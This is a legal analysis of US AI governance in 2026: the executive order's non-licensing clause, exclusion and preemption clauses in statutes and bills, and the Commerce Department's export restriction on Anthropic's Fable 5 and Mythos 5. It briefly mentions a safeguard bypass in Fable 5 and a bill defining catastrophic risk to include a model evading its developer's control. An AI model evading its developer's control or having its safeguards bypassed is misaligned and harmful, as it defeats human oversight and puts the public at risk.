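In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The order's drafters took the opposite approach. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces their May version, in which section 3(c) is identical to the one Trump later signed. Just Security mistakenly lists the clause among the changes made in June. Before the signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, explained the clause as a response to people who would call the review a back-door licensing scheme.

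The answer didn't satisfy Sacks. The White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony on May 21 but canceled it about three hours beforehand. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks had phoned Trump that morning to relay the industry's worry that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Fortune (2026) reported that he signed the revised order on June 2 without a ceremony.

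The only substantive change shortened the access window from up to 90 days to up to 30. Ninety days is a long time in this market, as Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which six models came out. Loring and colleagues argue that the administration would not have given up two-thirds of the window so easily if it had thought that time did much for safety. That may be right, but the administration could also have shortened the window to keep companies in a program they are free to leave.

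Some officials had wanted the framework to be mandatory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for language against mandatory licensing, a source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The May draft already contained that language, so they must have won the argument before then or fought afterward to keep the language in.

### Does the order forbid licensing?

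On the day Trump signed the order, Sacks wrote that it "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime". Some lawyers read it the same way. In *New AI Executive Order*, Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) told clients of the law firm Jenner & Block that it "explicitly prohibits" such requirements. Ropes & Gray wrote more cautiously that the order "disclaims" authority for them. The Hoover Institution stated the narrow reading precisely when it wrote that the order prohibits interpreting it as a mandate for licensing or preclearance.

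There is a decent argument for Sacks's reading. An agency needs legal authority for anything it requires of a private company. The officials who designed the framework got their assignment from section 3, so withholding the power to license had much the same effect as forbidding them to require licenses. The narrow reading also gives the clause very little effect, because the framework is voluntary by its own terms and an executive order can't impose a license on private companies without some other law behind it. One can reasonably infer that Trump was announcing a policy against licensing, and officials usually follow a president's policy even where no court would enforce it. A judge might also take the clause as modest evidence that the administration did not think it had a general power to license models.

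The clause also matters politically, because critics can cite it against the administration. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress calls the government's actions that summer, including the June 12 export restriction, a "stark contradiction" of the clause.

The narrow reading is still legally the better one. The words "construed to authorize" support it, and so does section 5(a). If section 3(c) stopped an agency from using a licensing power that Congress had given it, the order would impair that agency's authority, which section 5(a) rules out. The narrow reading leaves section 3(c) with little effect, but that isn't a serious objection, because lawyers often add clauses just to remove a doubt, and the drafters knew that people would suspect them of introducing licensing indirectly.

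Sacks's conduct also suggests that he didn't regard the clause as a complete safeguard. The May draft contained the same sentence, yet he reportedly warned Trump that the review could turn into licensing. About a week after the signing, he argued on television that an "FDA for AI" could make the United States lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

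Sacks is right that no agency can rely on section 3 to turn the framework into a licensing system, but he is wrong if he means that the order forbids licensing under export law or any other statute. The order also can't stop Congress from creating a license, and the benchmark might make that easier. Just Security's article argues that the NSA is building the hardest part of a mandatory regime, a test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that Trump erred by not making the review binding. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute sees a similar path and dislikes it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) cites his warning that open-ended orders can give officials more ways to control AI, including its content. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had not published the framework as of October 13, so outsiders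 could not compare its terms with the clause.

### How long the clause can last

A president can revoke or amend an executive order at any time by signing another one, without a vote or public comment. Biden's Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months before Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148. Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it, so three days later Trump signed another order directing agencies to suspend, revise or rescind such actions where they conflicted with his new policy.

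Trump or a successor could delete section 3(c) just as quickly, but that would not give any agency the power to license models, because the clause only withholds a power. The president would still need a statute. A president who wanted to give Sacks's reading legal force could order agencies not to license AI models under their existing powers, though the next president could cancel that order on the first day.

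The White House also issues new orders on AI often. On September 29, 2026, less than four months after Trump signed Order 14409, it unveiled another one together with an industry accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A developer planning a 2027 release would have to check what the current orders provide when the model is ready.

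## Whether a statutory exclusion limits later regulation

If Congress excluded AI licensing by statute, a president could not revoke the exclusion by signing another order. As of early December 2026, no federal statute contains such an exclusion. As of June 16, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, showed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent. The serious bills on frontier models since then have not been enacted.

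Among state laws, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 probably comes closest. When the state restricts the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes, the restriction has to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Montana would have trouble defending a broad license for AI models under that test, but the act doesn't rule one out, and it doesn't bind the federal government. (The European Union has banned prior authorization of online services in general since 2000.)

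How much an American exclusion would achieve depends on its wording and on who wants to regulate later.

### Four kinds of clause

Section 3(c) of Order 14409 is a non-authorization clause. Such a clause would work the same way in a statute, so an agency could not require a license under that statute but could still require one under another.

A prohibition clause forbids the license itself, so in a statute it would override licensing powers that Congress gave agencies earlier. But if the clause bans only licenses "under this Act", agencies keep any licensing powers they have under other acts.

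An exclusivity clause allows only the procedure it names. An official may still use that procedure to restrict a model, but only with the findings, hearings and deadlines that Congress attached to it.

A preemption clause stops states from regulating. A valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, so Congress could block state licensing of AI models and leave federal agencies free to license them. Congress must write the clause as a rule about private parties, because it can't give orders to state legislatures. The Supreme Court struck down a federal law for that reason in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), where the law told states not to authorize sports betting. The Court would probably uphold a clause that frees AI developers from state licenses, since it treated a similar clause for airlines as valid.

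| Clause | Typical wording | Effect on federal agencies | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-authorization | "Nothing in this Act authorizes a license" | They can't rely on this Act but may rely on another | None |
| Prohibition | "No agency may require a license" | They can't require one, unless the ban covers only one act | None |
| Exclusivity | "This procedure is the only means" | They must use the procedure or not act | None |
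| Preemption | "No state may require a license" | None | They can't require one |

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the position of EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. EPIC is right about presidents and about agencies that act without a mandate. But its position is slightly too broad as a general rule, because an agency that regulates within a power Congress gave it can displace conflicting state law.

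### Why no clause binds a later Congress

None of these clauses can stop a later Congress from licensing AI models. Each Congress holds the full legislative power that the Constitution grants, so the members elected in 2028 can repeal or override whatever the members elected in 2024 enacted. Otherwise voters could choose a new majority and find that it had less power than the old one. (Congress can make a change of mind expensive by having the government sign contracts, since it may owe damages for breaking them, but a clause about licensing isn't a contract.)

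Some statutes try to make themselves harder to override by requiring later legislation to do so explicitly. The Supreme Court has considered such requirements several times and has never held that the earlier statute prevailed just because the later one omitted the required words.

In *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955), the government sought to deport Carlos Marcello over a marijuana conviction. The officer who heard his case worked under immigration officials who also investigated and prosecuted such cases. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally forbids that arrangement, and later legislation can override the Act only "expressly". In 1952, Congress had created a separate procedure for deportation hearings and called it the "sole and exclusive procedure", in a provision that didn't mention the 1946 Act. The Supreme Court held that this was express enough and declined to require Congress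 to use "magical passwords".

*Dorsey v. United States* (2012) went further, because the later statute had no comparable wording. Edward Dorsey sold 5.5 grams of crack cocaine in 2008, when 5 grams triggered a mandatory minimum sentence. On August 3, 2010, Congress raised the threshold to 28 grams, and a judge sentenced Dorsey the following month. Under an 1871 statute, a repeal does not lift the penalty for an earlier crime unless the new act "shall so expressly provide". The 2010 act had no such provision, but the Supreme Court still ruled for Dorsey, five to four.

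Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the majority that a later Congress remains free to repeal the earlier statute, modify it or exempt a new law from it, and that it can do so by implication. The 1871 statute still had some effect, because the Court looked for a clear implication before departing from the old rule. It found one in the sentencing laws as a whole. The dissenters agreed that a clear enough implication would be sufficient, but they did not find one in those laws.

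Suppose that in 2027 Congress barred agencies from licensing AI models "unless a later statute expressly refers to this section". After a cyberattack in 2030, a new Congress creates a safety board and makes it a crime to release a frontier model without the board's approval, but forgets to cite the 2027 section. A court would almost certainly uphold the new licensing requirement, because the two laws can't both apply.

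The result would probably change if the 2030 law only told the board to "promote safe deployment". A court could give those words substantial effect without reading a license into them, and the 2027 clause would be a good reason to interpret them that way. An express-reference requirement therefore matters mainly when the later law is vague.

An exclusion in a statute would still last longer than one in an executive order, for political reasons. Repealing it takes another statute, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Two sponsors of federal AI legislation, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, seem to have had this in mind in June 2026. They wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

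### Why agencies and courts still have to follow it

Unlike Congress, an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. If a statute forbids it to license AI models, it can't override the ban with a regulation, however strong its policy reasons.

Agencies used to have more freedom to interpret an exclusion in a way that let them regulate. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, and they still respect discretion that Congress delegated to the agency, but they no longer defer to its reading just because the statute is ambiguous.

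*Loper Bright* matters for an exclusion that uses a word like "licensing". An agency might require developers to register AI models before release and keep the right to refuse registration. Before 2024, it could have argued that "licensing" was ambiguous and that it was reasonable to read the word as not covering registration. A judge today would look for the best reading, and would see that the Administrative Procedure Act lists registrations as licenses. The decision doesn't always help the developer, because a judge may conclude that the best reading of an exclusion is narrow.

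Developers have some protection even without an exclusion. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. General words in an old statute usually aren't enough. An agency that claimed a 1914 consumer protection law let it license every frontier model, for example, would very likely lose in court.

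A statutory exclusion would add little against agencies with vague powers, but much more against an agency with a clear and specific power that might reach AI, such as the power to license exports. It could also matter for national security powers in general, because the major questions doctrine offers less certain protection there. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a 2025 concurrence that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

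### Farm runoff and the Clean Water Act

For almost fifty years, Congress has used clauses that bar agencies from requiring certain permits. In 1972, it banned discharging pollutants into the nation's waters from a "point source", such as a pipe or ditch, without a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) didn't want to process a permit for every irrigation ditch, so it exempted many farms by regulation. An environmental group sued, and in 1977 the federal appeals court in Washington held that EPA could not exempt point sources covered by the statute.

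Congress then created the exemption itself, in what is now 33 U.S.C. 1342(l). Under that provision, EPA "shall not require a permit under this section" for discharges composed entirely of return flows from irrigated agriculture (water that drains back off the fields). EPA also may not directly or indirectly make a state require such a permit.

The exemption firmly protects farmers from EPA, because no administrator can end it by changing a rule. But it applies only to permits under that section, and it leaves states free to act on their own. California, for example, regulates discharges from irrigated land under its own water law. The word "entirely" also matters. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of the western states, revived a lawsuit over a drainage project in California's Central Valley because the trial judge had treated "entirely" as if it meant a majority.

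Congress has changed the list repeatedly:

- In 1987, while it was creating a permit program for industrial stormwater, it exempted uncontaminated runoff from mining and oil and gas operations.
- In 2005, it widened the oil and gas exemption to cover construction at those sites.
- In 2014, it added runoff from logging and other forestry work, after years of litigation over whether logging roads needed permits.

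Each of these changes widened the exclusion. Congress could have narrowed it but didn't, probably because an exemption creates an industry with a strong interest in keeping it. An exclusion for AI developers might last for the same reason, but its wording could still change. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a law overhauling federal environmental permits (News From The States, *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews*, 2026), and anyone who relies on an exemption would have to check it again.

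### TikTok and the "informational materials" exclusion

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block many kinds of transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Congress excluded information from this power in 1988 and widened the exclusion in 1994. The president's authority under the act "does not include" regulating or prohibiting, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, whatever their format. Congress listed publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs as examples. A separate exclusion protects personal communications that don't transfer anything of value.

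On August 6, 2020, Trump used the act against TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The Commerce Department then listed the banned transactions. App stores could no longer offer TikTok, and later deadlines would have cut off the hosting and network services it needed to run in the United States.

Two federal judges rejected the government's argument that it was regulating business deals and not videos. On September 27, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the ban on downloads hours before it was due to start. On October 30, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the wider set of restrictions in a suit by three people who made videos for the app. Both found that the restrictions would at least indirectly regulate the exchange of informational materials. Nichols blocked the remaining restrictions in December. These rulings were preliminary, and no appeals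 court decided the question, because President Joe Biden revoked Trump's order in June 2021.

This is one of the best examples of an exclusion limiting later regulation. The president had declared an emergency and cited national security, but a clause Congress had written decades earlier still stopped him.

It did not stop Congress. In April 2024, Biden signed a statute that made it unlawful to distribute or host TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it, with a deadline of January 19, 2025. Congress did not repeal the informational materials exclusion or need to. The exclusion limits what a president may do with emergency powers, and the new ban came from Congress directly. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute on January 17, 2025, rejecting a free-speech challenge. (Trump then put off enforcing it.)

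The exclusion may matter for AI too, because Congress carried it into the main export-control statute in 2018, subject to exceptions. A developer could argue that model weights are information in a new format. The government could answer that weights are closer to a working machine than to a film, and that Congress left some controlled exports outside the exclusion. The second answer seems stronger for a model with serious hacking abilities.

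### Tobacco, from no authority to premarket review

The statute in the tobacco case had no exclusion clause. Since 1938, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had regulated drugs and devices, which the statute defines to include products intended to affect "the structure or any function of the body". For decades the agency told Congress that it had no power over ordinary cigarettes. In August 1996 it reversed that position, classifying nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it, and restricted how companies could sell and advertise them to minors.

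The Supreme Court rejected FDA's claim of authority over tobacco by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). Nicotine seems to fit the statutory definition of a drug well, as the dissenters pointed out, but the majority read that definition together with the rest of what Congress had enacted. If cigarettes were devices, FDA would have had to take them off the market as unsafe, but Congress had passed six statutes on tobacco since 1965 that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that Congress was unlikely to have delegated a decision of such economic and political significance so cryptically. Courts later built the major questions doctrine partly on that passage.

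On June 22, 2009, nine years after the Supreme Court held that FDA could not regulate cigarettes, Congress gave the agency that power in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The Act requires prior approval in the full sense, because a company generally needs an FDA order before it can sell a tobacco product that was not on the market on February 15, 2007. Some products can qualify by being substantially equivalent to older ones, but the company still has to apply.

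The 2009 statute has its own exclusion, which bars FDA from banning all cigarettes or requiring companies to cut nicotine to zero. The act originally defined tobacco products as those made or derived from tobacco, so some e-cigarette makers switched to synthetic nicotine and claimed the act did not cover them. In March 2022, Congress extended the definition to nicotine from any source.

AI developers could take some comfort from the ruling in 2000, since no one wrote the older regulatory statutes with AI models in mind. But when a court rules that an old statute does not grant a power, the ruling can also help persuade Congress to grant it, because it shows Congress what the law lacks.

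### The exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most carefully written exclusion of any pending federal bill. Obernolte and Trahan sponsored it with four colleagues. The House referred it to committee on July 23 as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping someone build a biological or cyber weapon and a model evading its developer's control. "Imminent" means that the risk is present or impending.

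Section 8(l) makes this the exclusive means for any federal official, "including the President", to take an action that limits the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on that ground. It provides that no other law authorizes such an action unless that law "expressly refers to this section". It also makes a nonconforming action unenforceable and lets the developer sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

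The case for an exclusivity clause like this comes from June 2026. The Institute for Law & AI criticized the government for relying on improvised and possibly unlawful powers not designed for frontier AI, and for giving the company no due process. It thought this was a serious problem even if the decision itself was right. A new emergency power without an exclusivity clause would not fully solve the problem, because officials could still use the older powers whenever they found the new procedure inconvenient.

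Whether section 8(l) applies depends heavily on the official's reason for acting. If the section had been in force in June 2026, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would clearly have counted as a restriction on deployment. If the department sent it because it believed that someone was about to use the bypass to cause a billion dollars of damage, the letter would have been unenforceable. If the department's aim was to keep advanced hacking tools away from foreign nationals in general, section 8(l) would not have applied.

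A well-advised department would give the second reason. The drafters seem to have foreseen this, since the clause covers actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore win by proving mixed motives. But it would need evidence of what officials were thinking, and in a national security case much of that evidence could be classified.

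Oddly, the clause would also hold the government to a careful procedure when the danger was greatest, but leave officials with their older, looser tools for smaller or more distant dangers.

Section 8(l) would not prevent licensing either, because a license requirement doesn't rest on a judgment that a particular model presents an imminent risk. An agency with a clear power to license frontier models could probably use it without conflicting with section 8. The obstacle is that no agency has a clear and general power to license them.

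Under the requirement of an express reference, every existing statute on emergency powers, exports or defense production would lose whatever authority it gives for such actions, because it was written before section 8 and could not refer to it. The requirement would limit later statutes only to the extent that *Marcello* and *Dorsey* allow. If Congress in 2029 told the Energy Department to shut down any AI model about to cause a catastrophe, "notwithstanding any other law", a court would probably enforce that law even if it did not mention section 8.

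The history of wiretapping law shows why an exclusivity clause needs this kind of support. In 1978, Congress made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means of conducting electronic surveillance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency intercepted some Americans' international communications without the warrants that the 1978 act required. The Justice Department argued in 2006 that Congress had allowed this through its resolution authorizing military force against the attackers, which did not mention surveillance. Congress responded in 2008 by providing that only an express statutory authorization could permit electronic surveillance outside those laws.

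The department also argued in 2006 that the Constitution itself gave the president the power. A president could make the same argument against section 8(l), but it would be weak where a company is releasing a product domestically. In the Steel Seizure case of 1952, the Supreme Court held that President Harry Truman could not take over steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War.

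### State approval requirements under the two House drafts

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. That draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years but let states regulate use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

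A state license for large training runs would clearly have fallen under that ban. A state license to release a model is a harder case, because release comes between development and deployment. California could have argued that it was regulating deployment, and a developer could have answered that a rule about which models companies may release controls how they build them. A drafter who wants to preempt release licenses would do better to mention them explicitly.

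Section 9 of the July bill came closer to doing so. Under it, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The sponsors had spent seven weeks narrowing the preemption, according to a Trahan release on Capitol Releases. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the change to these three functions.

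The bill covers state approval requirements in its part on auditing, which deals with outside assessment of whether a developer complies with any requirement related to catastrophic risks. The bill's examples include a requirement to obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" as a condition of developing or releasing a model.

Read very literally, section 9 covers outside assessment of compliance with an approval rule, not the rule itself. It also refers to assessment by a "person" other than the developer, and courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include a government. A state could therefore argue that the clause doesn't cover its own agency reviewing models with its own staff. That argument isn't frivolous, but it would probably fail because it would leave the list of approvals with little purpose.

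Even on the broader reading, states would have kept a good deal of power. The clause concerns only catastrophic risks, so it would not cover a licensing requirement meant to prevent discrimination or fraud. The bill also preserves state laws that protect minors, general laws that don't target AI developers, and rules for state purchasing. A state could probably require approval before a company offers a companion chatbot to children. It could certainly refuse to buy a model for its own offices until an official had approved it.

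The word "new" would also have caused trouble, because a state could argue that duties it had already enacted weren't new. The sponsors intended the ban to reach those duties, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide the question from the text. "New" could also mean additional to the federal duties. That reading fits the ban on states "enforcing" such laws and is probably the better one.

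The July clause covered a narrower subject than the June draft but could have lasted much longer, because section 9 has no expiry date. The bill requires licenses for the organizations that audit the largest developers, but a developer would not need a license to release a model, so the clause would not have replaced state approval with federal approval.

### The revised bill

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, and promised the full text later. According to Hashim and colleagues, Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by December 4, although the two were still talking.

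The preemption clause is no longer in its July form. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three serious frontier bills, including this one, would preempt stronger state laws, and called that a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The July text would have barred California from imposing stricter duties than the federal ones on transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The revised approach would allow such duties and presumably also let California require approval before release, within constitutional limits.

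It is less clear whether the exclusivity clause survives. The revised bill would still let the government block dangerous models, so some version of the emergency power remains, but Hashim and colleagues do not mention whether it is still the only lawful means. A developer reading the final text should look for that clause first, because without it the Commerce Department could choose between an emergency order, with whatever safeguards Congress attaches, and another letter like the one it sent in June. The July bill, H.R. 9925, lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so either clause would need a new bill to become law after that.

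## Export licenses as a way to restrict a model

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted two of Anthropic's models under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is not an AI statute. The act lets the government require a license before a sensitive item leaves the United States or reaches a foreigner. It clearly covers shipping a machine tool to Iran, but it is much less certain whether it covers letting a Canadian use a chatbot.

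### What the export rules control

Under the act (available on govinfo), the president "shall control" the export of items subject to US jurisdiction. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. An item can be a commodity, software or technology. The U.S. Code defines technology to include information, in physical form or not, that is "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item".

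Most of the purposes Congress listed for export controls concern weapons, terrorism and foreign militaries, but one is to keep items out of activities meant to disrupt critical infrastructure. That describes the worry about models that could be used for hacking fairly well. Congress also told the government to use export controls only as far as necessary, and only after fully considering their effect on the economy.

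An exporter has to work through several questions:

1. Do the regulations cover the item at all?
2. Is it on the department's control list, and does the list require a license for the country it is going to?
3. If not, do separate rules about dangerous users and uses require one anyway?
4. Does an exception apply?

Most ordinary products need no export license. A company that needs one applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application, according to S&P Global (2026). BIS can't charge a fee. Congress has said in a nonbinding "sense of Congress" provision of the U.S. Code that a decision should come within 30 days.

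### When access counts as an export

Sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which the regulations call a deemed export. For example, if an AI company in San Francisco lets an Indian engineer on a temporary visa copy a controlled model's weights, the law treats this as an export to India. Her colleague with a green card is not a foreign person under the act, so letting him copy them is not a deemed export.

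*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published three days after the Anthropic letter, distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its dangerous outputs and on access to it. Weights fit the export rules best, because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect the developer's foreign staff, not its customers.

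Export controls could plausibly apply to a model's outputs too. Instructions for building a hacking tool that the regulations control may themselves be controlled technology. This theory doesn't cover ordinary outputs such as recipes, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that the developer's filters can't reliably stop the dangerous answers.

In his letter, Lutnick treated access itself as an export, which is the hardest theory to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't have it now. The House passed the bill in January 2026. A pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law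 means, though, because legislators often write bills just to remove doubt.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a better argument from the regulations. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, so potential access is not enough. Someone who prompts Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it, yet the regulations don't count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison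 is less useful for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. But a hosted model isn't sent abroad when a customer in Toronto uses it. A judge with no reason to defer to the department would probably conclude that ordinary use of a hosted model doesn't export the model.

### Published weights and informational materials

The export regulations largely exclude published software and technology, so they mostly do not apply to a developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download and share. The exclusion protects free access to information, a concern that also came up when developers went to court to challenge export licenses for encryption code.

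The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have used this exclusion because so many people had access to its software. That seems doubtful because, although hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, Anthropic never published the weights.

The department might try to get around the exclusion by sending a developer a letter before the weights are published. It is unclear whether the exclusion would then protect the developer.

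In section 4813(b) of the act, printed on govinfo, Congress kept the "informational materials" limit that blocked Trump's first TikTok ban. The Harvard essay also says that the export regulations lack this limit, but they can't go further than the act allows.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

Before the government tried a letter, it tried a general rule, a regulation on AI chips and models that BIS issued on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, and required a license to send those weights to any country.

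Exceptions considerably narrowed the license requirement. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied jurisdictions could send weights to most of the world without a license if they stored the weights securely, though this exception did not cover China or Russia. BIS also excluded published weights from the control, along with any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because restricting a closed model would achieve little if anyone could download a better one.

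The rule imposed a true licensing requirement on moving model weights across borders. It did not treat chatting with a model as exporting it.

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, Lutnick had no working category for Fable 5 on the control list in June 2026, so he turned to the rules on dangerous users.

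### The letter to Anthropic

A statutory provision reproduced by LegalFix allows the Commerce Department to tell exporters "individually by specific notice" that they need a license. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through "is informed" letters, which take effect without a draft rule or public comment. BIS has sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters usually concern particular customers, but the one to Anthropic covered nearly the whole world.

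News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country, or to a foreign person anywhere, including in the United States. Anthropic described this as a ban on access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Read literally, the sentence also covered Americans using Fable 5 abroad, but not those using it in the United States.

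Lutnick cited two sources of authority. Section 4817(b)(1) of the act covers interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the regulations covers items that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. He wrote that officials feared Anthropic's models might be diverted to such services, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

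Section 744.22(b) is a poor basis for a worldwide ban because it concerns named countries. The government could answer that a Chinese agency can easily open an account through a company in Singapore. That worry is reasonable, but the same argument would justify a worldwide license requirement for almost any online service with a military use.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026), and couldn't check its users' nationality in that time. As a result, Americans also lost access, although the export rule did not cover them.

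### What the two sides said about the danger

Officials said they had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. One of them blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

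Anthropic said the other models that could reproduce the exploit included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, keeping Fable 5 away from China would have done little about that exploit. The department may have feared that the same trick would unlock something worse, but it published no evidence with the letter.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his evidence and criteria, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required for an "is informed" letter. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of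 the dissemination of the model", and named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that does such assessments.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the same center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department must have worried less about how often the safeguards failed than about what the underlying model could do when they failed.

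### How the department lifted the restriction

Lutnick lifted the restriction in two steps. On June 26 he exempted Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, although to far fewer users. For the two weeks before that, the license requirement had applied to any foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped to fix the problem.

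On June 30 he withdrew the requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* says the exact terms of those commitments remain undisclosed. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes giving the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and providing computing power for government testing.

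| Who wanted to use the models | License needed from June 12 | License needed from June 26 | License needed from June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens and permanent residents in the United States | None | None | None |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Fable 5 only | None |
| Foreign employees of approved organizations | Both models | Fable 5 only | None |
| Other foreign users | Both models | Both models | None |

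### How little the courts can review

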